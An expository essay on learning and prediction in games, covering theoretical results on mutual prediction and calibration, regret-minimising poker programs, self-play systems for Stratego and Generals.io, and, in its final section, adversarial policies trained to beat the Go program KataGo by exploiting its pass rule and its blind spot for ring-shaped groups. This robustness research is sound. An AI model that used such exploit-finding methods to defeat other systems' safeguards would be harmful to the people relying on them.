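If the private amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other's behaviour. Learning to predict only requires the average squared gap between a player's forecasts and the probabilities the opponent actually uses to shrink towards zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

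Players can still predict each other badly even if they correctly judge how likely each possible opponent is, given the play so far. Their forecasts can be right on average across those opponents but badly wrong about the actual one, who is certain to show heads.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, at least one player fails to predict the other, but the other player may still predict very well. Suppose A forecasts from how often B has shown heads, and B has worked this out. A shows heads whenever B's share of heads is above a certain threshold and tails whenever it is below, so B shows the opposite and wins every round, even though B's heads and tails come out nearly even. Foster and Young's result is therefore about the limits of mutual prediction, and it gives no reason to think that an AI system couldn't predict people who were unable to predict it.

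The result also depends on the players maximising exactly. A real person at B's point of indifference would hardly notice a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and might well keep tossing a coin. Players who choose almost-best responses, test simple hypotheses about each other and drop the ones that fail can learn to predict each other to within a small margin nearly all the time.

An outside observer may also find regularities where the players find none. If both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, forecasting each other's actions from past frequencies, the long-run frequencies of their actions approach equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that an analyst could then describe average behaviour correctly even though the players keep failing to predict each other. The theorem also doesn't cover a player who learns the other's plans from a spy or has a copy of the other's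 program, because it allows only observed actions as evidence.

Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game, with any number of players, if the private amounts follow a normal distribution. But in this general case they prove only that prediction fails with some probability, which could be small. And failing to predict need not hurt a player much, since in a game near matching pennies either player can always toss a coin instead.

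### Simple beliefs and complicated replies

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that predicting and optimising can conflict even when the players know each other's payoffs.

In repeated rounds of ordinary matching pennies, each player might believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, always showing heads or always showing tails, and give each possibility some probability. Either player could learn to predict any of these three strategies. But none of them is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who thinks the opponent may always show the same side should exploit what the first round reveals. From the second round on, one best plan for the player who wants to match is to show whatever the opponent showed in the first round. For the other player, it is to show the opposite of what the matcher showed in the first round. Each player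 therefore follows a strategy that the other considered impossible.

Suppose both show heads in the first round. The matcher then shows heads forever and the opponent shows tails forever. After seeing heads followed by tails, the matcher has ruled out both fixed habits and is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin. A thousand more tails will not change this, because no other explanation is left. Since every action looks equally good against a fair coin, the matcher has no reason to switch and loses every round from the second onwards. The opponent, who has seen only heads, predicts the matcher perfectly.

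Nachbar shows that letting the players believe in more strategies does not solve the problem, because richer beliefs call for a more flexible response, which again falls outside the enlarged set. A set of every possible strategy would include the best response, but no player could learn to predict everything in it, because for any forecasting rule there is an opponent who does the opposite of what the rule forecasts. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are even-handed in a sense that Nachbar calls neutral, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar concludes that the players may fail to learn, but the argument does not show that they must fail or even that failure is likely.

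Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to prepare for opponents they would never meet. Nachbar's argument relies on what he later called an "evil twin", an opponent whose strategy makes yours a bad one. In many games such a twin would also hurt himself, which a rational opponent would not do. If players only have to learn how rational opponents play, learning becomes possible in many coordination games, such as two drivers working out which side of a narrow road to use. It remains blocked in matching pennies, where the twin gains by making you lose. This suggests that the main obstacle is conflict between the players' interests, and that players can often learn to handle mutual dependence alone.

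### Learning that never settles

Real people usually favour moves that have paid off, rather than computing best responses to beliefs about entire strategies. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who learn this way in games with 50 possible moves each. The payoffs were random numbers, so the results describe typical complicated games rather than one designed to be hard to learn.

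Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates all 50 scores at each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mixture of moves

The probability of using a move is then proportional to e^(βQ). Three numbers govern what happens:

- α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 1 only the latest step counts, and at α = 0 the players remember everything equally.
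- β is the intensity of choice, which determines how strongly a difference in scores affects behaviour.
- Γ measures how the two players' payoffs are related. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 one player's payoffs tell you nothing about the other's.

Memory has a large effect because the scores accumulate. Galla and Farmer set β at 0.01. If α is also 0.01, a move that steadily earns one unit more than another builds a lead of 100 in its score, and the player uses it 2.7 times as often. If α is 0.001, the lead grows to 1,000 and the player uses the better move about 22,000 times as often. Players with long memories therefore strongly favour moves that earn only slightly more, and their opponents can react to that preference.

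When the game was nearly zero-sum and memories were short, the players' probabilities usually settled down. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, they usually kept changing. In some runs they cycled, and in others they were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grew until the later behaviour had nothing in common. The most complicated chaos appeared with long memories and moderately opposed interests, at Γ of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In one such run, moves dropped out of use for long periods, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly became very likely. The payoffs alternated between quiet and turbulent periods, much as price changes do in financial markets.

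The updating rule contains no randomness, so all of this came from the two players adapting to each other. Small errors grow as they do in weather forecasting, in this case because the players are learning.

How much this limits a good predictor depends on the kind of motion. A careful observer could spot a cycle, or even simple chaos, by looking for earlier moments that resembled the present one. In complicated chaos, near repeats are so rare that no realistic amount of data would contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play. They did not test this against better methods, since Alice and Bob used the same simple rule with the same settings, and neither tried to work out what the other was doing. Even in chaotic play, someone who knew Bob's rule, scores and payoffs could calculate his next probabilities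 exactly, though not those far in the future. Estimates from laboratory games put people's settings near or inside the chaotic range, although most of those games had only a few possible moves.

When many players learn at once, they may settle on choices that leave them worse off than necessary. In *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024) simulated groups of typically 256 players who repeatedly chose between two actions, such as buying and selling. Fixed random numbers determined how much each player's choice helped or hurt each of the others. When these effects were mutual and the players had long memories, they settled on choices worth about 1.40 each on average. The best possible arrangement was worth about 1.53, but finding it would have taken a central planner with enormous computing power and knowledge of every relationship. Shorter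 memories led to overreaction and cycles, and more one-sided relationships led to chaos. The players learned the equilibrium, which was to choose at random, only when the game was zero-sum and their memories were long.

Nobody could have predicted who would do well, because a different starting point or a tiny change in the relationships produced a different set of winners. The group still earned about 92% of the maximum, so an outcome can be close to the best available even when its details are impossible to forecast. All the players learned by the same simple rule, as in Galla and Farmer's simulations, so the results don't show how well one far better learner would do among them.

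### When one player knows more

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) shows that a player who starts out knowing less than an equally rational opponent can fail to catch up through experience, even if the game goes on forever.

In the model, one player knows the payoffs of both sides. The other has only a signal, which reveals the true game with some probability and is otherwise uninformative. Each player chooses a learning algorithm for the whole series of rounds, and a pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player could gain in the long run by switching to another. The benchmark is a player's Stackelberg value, the most that player could earn by committing to a strategy first if the other then plays a best response.

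The informed player can always reach this benchmark in some equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct cases in which the other player cannot reach it in any equilibrium if the signal is less than perfectly reliable.

The construction uses two possible games that look identical to the less informed player. Imagine a factory that buys a part every month from a supplier, who alone knows what the part costs to make. If the factory learned that the cost was low, it would insist on a low price, so the supplier does better to bargain every month as though the cost were high. In some equilibria, the factory may even discover the true cost but be unable to profit from it, because if its algorithm were designed to use that discovery, the supplier would have chosen an algorithm that kept the cost hidden.

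Earlier studies had concluded the opposite, that an uninformed player can always catch up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponents in those studies, who typically responded to each round without considering what their moves revealed. The disadvantage also disappears if the less informed player has an independent source of information that improves over time. And if neither player knows the game fully, the one who starts with the worse signal may learn faster and overtake the other. An AI system with better information than its rivals might therefore keep that advantage through years of dealings, but people might also keep an advantage over the system if they know something it can learn only by dealing with them.

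### Forecasting against an adversary

The opponent who does the opposite of any forecast has a counterpart in the theory of weather forecasting. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. The outcome then jumps at 50%, the same kind of jump that kept retrained forecasts alternating between 1 and 0. No fixed rule can forecast this weather well, because the adversary can work out each forecast in advance. For example, it rains every time the forecast is 30% and stays dry every time it is 80%.

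Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The adversary may know the forecaster's method, the odds of each possible forecast and the whole record, but has to choose the weather before the forecaster makes the random draw. An adversary who could wait for the announcement would still prevent calibration.

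One way to do this is to hedge the track record, as Foster and Hart do in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. When the forecast was 40%, it rained on six more days than those forecasts implied, and when it was 50%, on three fewer. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the record at 40% and improve the record at 50%, while a dry day would do the reverse. If each change is weighted by the size of the existing error, these odds make the expected improvement and the expected damage nearly cancel *whether or not it rains*. Finer steps than 10% make the remainder smaller. Unless some forecast already has a perfect record, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because it can't rain less often than a 0% forecast implies or more often than a 100% forecast implies.

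Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a shorter proof using the minimax theorem. If the adversary had to reveal its odds first, the forecaster could announce those odds as its forecast. The theorem then implies that the forecaster also has a randomised plan that works without knowing the odds.

A forecaster can become calibrated by hedging, without knowing anything about the weather, so calibration is much weaker than foresight. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes) of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement, which measures how much outcomes vary among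 days with the same forecast. Randomising can drive the calibration error to zero against any adversary but guarantees nothing about refinement.

Stricter tests only partly solve the problem. Checking odd and even days separately would catch the forecaster who always says 50% in that example. But if the weather keeps repeating two wet days and then two dry ones, half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, so the same forecaster passes. Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. It applies to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with the same high probability. A calibrated record shows that past forecasts agree with past frequencies, but it is weak evidence about what will happen tomorrow.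 Foster and Young's players have to predict what the opponent is about to do, so their failure is consistent with the calibrated forecaster's success.

Calibration is still useful for making decisions. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a player who always makes the best response to calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, for any bounded payoffs. In the earlier example, player A forecast from past frequencies and lost every round. A's forecasts stayed near 50% and B showed heads about half the time, so the forecasts looked right overall. But B always showed tails when the forecast was slightly above A's point of indifference, and heads when it was slightly below. A calibrated forecaster could not keep making that mistake, and would average at least about zero in ordinary matching pennies, even against an opponent like B.

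## Poker and Stratego: winning without predicting the opponent

A player with no regret does at least as well in the long run as the best single fixed action would have done. A program can achieve this by playing against itself, and in a two-player zero-sum game its average play then approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Poker programs trained this way overtook the best professionals in 2017, and other forms of self-play have since produced superhuman players of games with far more hidden information. These programs make little attempt to predict what a particular human opponent will do next.

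### Regret matching

The basic method, regret matching, dates from 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round.

Suppose a player shows paper, the opponent shows scissors, and the player loses $1. Rock would have won $1, which is $2 better, and scissors would have drawn, which is $1 better. The regrets are 2 for rock, 1 for scissors and 0 for paper. In the next round the player chooses at random in proportion to these regrets, playing rock with probability two thirds and scissors with probability one third.

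After each round the player adds the new regrets to the old ones. A winning round produces negative regrets, because the other actions would have done worse, and an action whose total is zero or below drops out of the mix for the time being. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Player shows | Opponent shows | Total regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Next mix (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
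| 1 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |
| 2 | rock | paper | 2, 1, 3 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1 |

After the third round, the player is certain to play scissors, so an opponent who knows the method will play rock. Neller and Lanctot warn that such an opponent can exploit each new bias before the player learns to regret it.

The damage is limited, though. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007), which brought the method to poker, proves a bound for a version that compares each action with the average payoff of the current mix. In rock-paper-scissors, the average regret after T rounds is at most 2√3/√T dollars, whatever the opponent does, or about 3.5 cents a round after 10,000 rounds. The best single sign always earns at least zero in hindsight, because the three signs' payoffs add up to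 zero in every round. So even an opponent who knows the player's exact probabilities, but not the random draw, can win at most about 3.5 cents a round on average over those 10,000 rounds.

The method's strategy depends on its opponent. If the opponent shows rock 40% of the time and the other signs 30% each, the method learns to show paper, which earns 10 cents a round. When it plays a copy of itself, each side's mix keeps swinging in response to the other's, but the average of all the mixes approaches one third for each sign.

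### From low regret to equilibrium

The average has this property in every two-player zero-sum game. To see why, suppose A and B have played many rounds and A has won v per round on average, so B has won −v. Suppose also that each has an average regret below some small number ε.

- A's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned A more than v + ε against what B did. A fixed strategy earns the same against B's changing mixes, taken together, as it would against B's average mix. So B's average strategy holds any opponent to v + ε.
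- By the same argument, A's average strategy holds any opponent to −v + ε. Because one side's loss is the other's gain, it guarantees A at least v − ε.
- If the two average strategies now meet, A gets at least v − ε and could get at most v + ε by switching to something else. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, so the pair is within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium.

The argument holds only for zero-sum games, because its second step turns a limit on B's winnings into a guarantee for A. In a general-sum game, limiting what B can win doesn't guarantee A any particular payoff.

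This argument doesn't require either player to predict the other, because regret matching needs only a record of what each action would have earned. Foster and Young's rational players failed to learn each other's behaviour in games of this kind, but they needed to forecast accurately what the opponent would do next.

### Why a poker player has to bluff

Poker adds hidden cards and a sequence of decisions. A tiny version shows how hidden cards change the game. Two players each put $1 in the pot. One, the bettor, gets an ace or a queen with equal probability and keeps it hidden, while the opponent always holds a king. The bettor can check, and the higher card wins the pot, or bet another $1. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins.

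The bettor should always bet with the ace but bluff with the queen only some of the time. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent learns to fold to every bet, and the bettor wins $1 with the ace and loses $1 with the queen, for an average of zero. If the bettor always bluffs, the opponent calls every time, and the average is again zero. If the bettor bluffs with one queen in three, a quarter of the bets come from a queen. Calling then wins $3 once for every three times it loses $1, which is exactly as good as folding, and the bettor averages 33 cents a hand whatever the opponent does. In poker, unlike in chess, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) give this as one reason why hidden information makes a game far more complex.

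The opponent's equilibrium strategy is to call two bets in three. Against this strategy, a cautious bettor who checks with an ace wins $1, when betting would have won an average of $1.67. The opponent gains the difference without noticing the mistake or having studied the bettor. In rock-paper-scissors, every action does equally well against the equilibrium mix, but in poker many do worse than others, and it takes great skill just to break even against a strong equilibrium strategy.

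### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A complete poker strategy covers every situation that could arise, and there are far too many complete strategies to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method of Zinkevich and colleagues, instead keeps a separate set of regrets for each *information set*, a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. "I hold a queen and nobody has bet" is one information set.

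If every choice in the tiny game starts at fifty-fifty, bluffing with the queen loses 50 cents on average, because the opponent folds half the time, while checking loses $1. The current mix of the two loses 75 cents, so bluffing has a regret of 0.25. The program multiplies this by a "counterfactual" weight, the probability of reaching this point if the bettor were trying to get there. Here that is the one-half chance of a queen. Because only bluffing has a positive regret, the bettor bluffs with every queen in the next round. Meanwhile the opponent's regrets favour calling, so bluffs start to lose $2 each and the bettor's regrets move back towards checking. The choices go back and forth, but their averages approach bluffing with one queen in three and calling two bets in three.

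Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. A player can therefore reduce overall regret by reducing the regret at each information set separately. If both players do this, their average strategies approach equilibrium, by the argument above.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and just under 10¹⁸ possible situations. This was too many to handle directly, so they grouped similar hands together and solved a simplified game with about 1.65 × 10¹² situations. After 2 billion practice hands, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. An opponent might do better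 in the full game by making distinctions that the simplified game ignores, but they could not measure exploitability there.

### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit poker, in which players choose how much to bet, is much larger, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the two-player version. Before the match, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game that had fewer bet sizes and treated similar hands as the same. During a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Overnight, it filled gaps in the blueprint.

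In the second part, a program could save effort by assuming that the opponent has been following the blueprint, but an opponent can exploit that assumption by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method, which looks for a new strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent holds. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods in small poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The safer method cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's every time. Assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint did even better in one game, but in another it left the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it would have been without recalculating.

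In January 2017 Libratus played four leading professionals for 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand and beat each professional individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts the total at $1,766,250 in chips, or nearly $15 a hand. Luck is very unlikely to explain this result over so many hands.

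Brown and Sandholm designed Libratus to use the professionals' play to fix gaps in its own strategy rather than to exploit their mistakes, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in turn. The professionals probed for weaknesses, and each night Libratus picked out bet sizes that they had used often and that its blueprint covered badly, and computed sound replies to them. These improvements worked against any opponent. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that Libratus also made aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level poker at the time.

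Most poker games have more than two players, and in those games the argument from low regret to equilibrium fails. With two opponents, a fixed strategy may earn a different amount against their actual play than against their separate average strategies, because their choices may have been correlated across rounds. Even an exact equilibrium would protect a player less than in a two-player game, because the others may be following a different equilibrium, like the two drivers on the narrow road.

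Gibson notes in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) that counterfactual regret minimisation had nevertheless produced winning programs for three-player games in the annual computer poker competition, although theorists understood its behaviour in such games much less well. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), extended this success to six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned its blueprint strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 in rented computing.

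During a hand, Pluribus looked only a limited distance ahead. Beyond that point, it let every player choose among four ways of playing instead of assuming a single fixed one. These were the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided plan would do badly against at least one of them. Before acting, Pluribus also computed what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets revealed little about the hand it had.

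Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are less certain than the Libratus result, since each margin is only about two standard errors from zero, but they are consistent with each other. Pluribus's results also held fairly steady, even though its strategy never adapted to the professionals and they had thousands of hands to find a flaw in it.

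Poker may be an unusually favourable game for a six-player test. Players often fold early, so many hands soon come down to two people, and the rules forbid teaming up. A game that rewards alliances would be much harder to play well without working out what the other players want.

### Ataraxos and Stratego

A player in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can consider them all. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a ten-by-ten board, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and tries to capture the other side's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. The methods behind Libratus and Pluribus are impractical for Stratego because the computation they need grows with the number of possibilities. A multi-year industrial project that spent millions of dollars on computing had failed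 to overtake the best human players.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego only by playing against itself. One neural network arranges the pieces and another moves them. After each batch of games, training raises the probability of choices that led to wins.

This kind of learning tends to go round in circles or become chaotic when applied naively to a game of hidden information, like the simulated players of Galla and Farmer. Sokota and colleagues damped these swings by limiting how far the networks could change at each step and adding a penalty that pulled the networks towards random play. Both the steps and the penalty started large and shrank during training. When the penalty faded too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost its variety, stopped learning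 and often became easy to exploit, while fading it too slowly left the program weaker than it could have been.

A separate network estimates the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces. It tries each candidate move against these arrangements, plays up to 40 moves ahead with its own move network acting for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In the match described below, this took about 1.3 seconds per move.

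In one sense, this is predicting the opponent. But the estimating network trained only on games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates which arrangements would be likely if the opponent were another Ataraxos. It has no model of how people, individually or in general, place their pieces. Its training also includes a standard technique to keep its estimates sensible in unfamiliar positions, such as those a human might create.

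Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 of the 20 games, drew four and lost one. Strong Stratego players randomise often, so weaker players beat stronger ones more often than in chess, and top players usually beat each other by narrow margins. The format also favoured Niemeijer, who had time to prepare between games during the three-week series and knew that the program's strategy would not change. According to the game archive *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. In a demonstration at the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

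However, nobody has calculated the exploitability of Ataraxos in the full game, and an opponent may need more than 20 games to find a flaw. Self-play programs for other games have beaten champions and later lost to opponents who found a flaw. The match is therefore strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than the best human, but weaker evidence that it is secure against every opponent.

Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. The main run took a week on 16 H100s, a type of processor common in AI training, and covered 163 million games. It used about one five-hundredth as much computing as the earlier industrial project. Training the network that estimates hidden pieces took another four days on four H100s. Similar programs beat three champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card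 game in which two players team up against a third. They also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but by playing with copies of themselves, which is a different problem from cooperating with people.

### Generals.io

Stratego players take turns and have time to think, but in the online game Generals.io, both players move at once every half second. Each commands a growing army on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and tries to capture the enemy's base, called the general. They see only their own squares, the adjacent ones, and a scoreboard of each side's total land and army. A player can feint on one side and send the real attack around the other, out of the opponent's sight.

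Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It started from random play, used no human games, and was rewarded only for winning or losing. Two random players almost never find each other's general on a full-size map, which left the program nothing to learn from, so Straka and colleagues started the generals two to six squares apart and moved them further away as the program improved. For competitive play they used a running average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand training steps, because it beat the latest version. They suggest that the average keeps skills against styles of play that the latest version no longer meets. Averaging has a similar advantage in regret matching, though no theorem guarantees it here.

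The program then spent two months on the public two-player ladder and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against Mithraaaa, whom the game's players regard as the best ever, it won 189 games and lost 67, or about a quarter. Against shimatetsu, the other top human, it won 32 and lost 18, though luck matters more in a shorter series. Even a clearly stronger player loses often in a fast game with so much hidden, as Weisiger expects a perfect intelligence would in war. But over hundreds of games, the stronger player still wins far more games than it loses.

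The program also became good at finding what the opponent hides. Straka and colleagues examined one component of the network whose activity seems to track where the enemy general might be. They divided the map into 64 patches and tested the component in games between copies of the program. After the armies had met but before the general had come into view, it pointed to the correct patch 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess, and was within one patch 79% of the time. They did not test whether the network's moves depend on this component. If the moves do depend on it, self-play taught the program to infer hidden facts from indirect evidence, which is part of what people mean by reading an opponent.

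### What self-play needs

All of these games have fixed rules that settle who the players are, what each may do and when the game ends, so MacIntyre's worry about which game is being played does not arise. When the professionals made an unusual bet against Libratus, the bet was still legal under the rules the program already had, so it could compute a reply overnight. In a labor negotiation, no list of legal moves covers a union leader who hopes for a job with the employer.

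The programs also had perfect simulators. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in theirs, and it matched the official game on every square at every turn. Nobody can run a comparable check on a simulated coalition crisis. The network that estimates hidden pieces for Ataraxos could learn because the simulator recorded where every piece really was, whereas a government may never find out what its rival knew or intended. Calculating regret requires even more information, because it compares what happened with what *would* have happened after a different choice. The rules of rock-paper-scissors determine what would have happened, but historians can still disagree about that a century after a war.

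A clear score is just as important. Chips, captured flags and captured generals show clearly who won, and in the two-player games one side's gain is the other's loss. A government at war may care about territory, casualties, its allies and the next election, and its ministers may weigh these differently. If the designers choose the wrong weights, self-play will still find a strong strategy, but for priorities that aren't the government's.

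Finally, the programs could replay their games almost without limit. A person who played ten games of Stratego a day would need about 45,000 years to match the 163 million that Ataraxos played in a week. But playing more games does not correct a mistake in the simulator.

Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that such a system could one day help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues expect practical uses where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Some real situations, such as auctions, come close. The auctioneer publishes the rules and the score is money, so a bidder can simulate the bidding exactly, but still has to guess what the goods are worth to everyone else. If that guess is wrong, the bidder's strategy may be suited to an auction with different valuations. Similarly, Moriarty's odds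 guarantee him less when he has misjudged how bad Holmes's escape would be for him.

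## Go: superhuman programs that lose to weaker opponents

Go meets all the requirements for training by self-play, and both players see the whole board. Programs trained this way play far better than any human. Yet since 2022, people have beaten some of the strongest ones with a strategy that fails against ordinary amateurs.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it, and exploitability measures the shortfall. Ratings from ordinary games capture only average strength. Suppose a program badly misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. It will lose at most one game in 10,000 because of this flaw, too few to show up in a rating. But an opponent who knows about the flaw and can create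 such a position in nine games out of ten will win about that many.

In principle, a Go player could be free of such flaws. Unlike a poker player, a perfect Go player could announce its entire plan beforehand and lose nothing by it. But nobody can compute that plan, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Every program therefore relies on approximations and must have weaknesses, though they might be very hard to find.

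### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo, written by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then tries out those moves and the likely replies. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

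Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to later versions as it began to win, and then let KataGo search for longer. The adversary learned to exploit the habits of a single opponent, whereas Libratus tried to be safe against every opponent.

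The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones inside territory that KataGo had practically won. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for the territory because the stones were still in it. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and was set to use them, though human players would have agreed that the stones were dead and removed them. The trick was easy to block. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

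They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a very good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

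### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The adversary first plays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. KataGo surrounds a few of the adversary's stones, which look dead, and in doing so joins its own stones into a ring. The adversary then builds a second wall around the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one game in which this began at move 74 and took more than 100 moves. KataGo had many chances to save its stones but kept playing elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

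Wu offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026). An eye is normally false, meaning it won't protect its group, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb fails when a group loops back on itself, but such loops are so rare that a network can play well without learning the exception. More search helps only up to a point, because it uses the same network to choose moves and judge the resulting positions.

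The adversary is good at setting up this one mistake and poor at nearly everything else. Amateurs beat it because they don't make the mistake.

### Why skill is not a single ladder

Other superhuman programs also have the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against them.

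People used the trick more successfully because they could adapt it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

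KataGo is far stronger than these people by ordinary standards. In July 2026 it played a match against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human. Shin started with two extra stones because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the match 2–1, and took the last game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Pelrine could beat KataGo by playing for the ring even after giving it nine stones, although the best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat it by playing good Go.

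The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a rating list can't represent them, because it ranks every player on one scale. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. That may be true when all the players are trying to play well, but an opponent looking for a weakness has no reason to play well in general.

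Versions of KataGo from different stages of training also had different weaknesses. The adversary that beat the final version did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier, much weaker one. Either that early version lacked the weakness, or the same attack could not exploit it.

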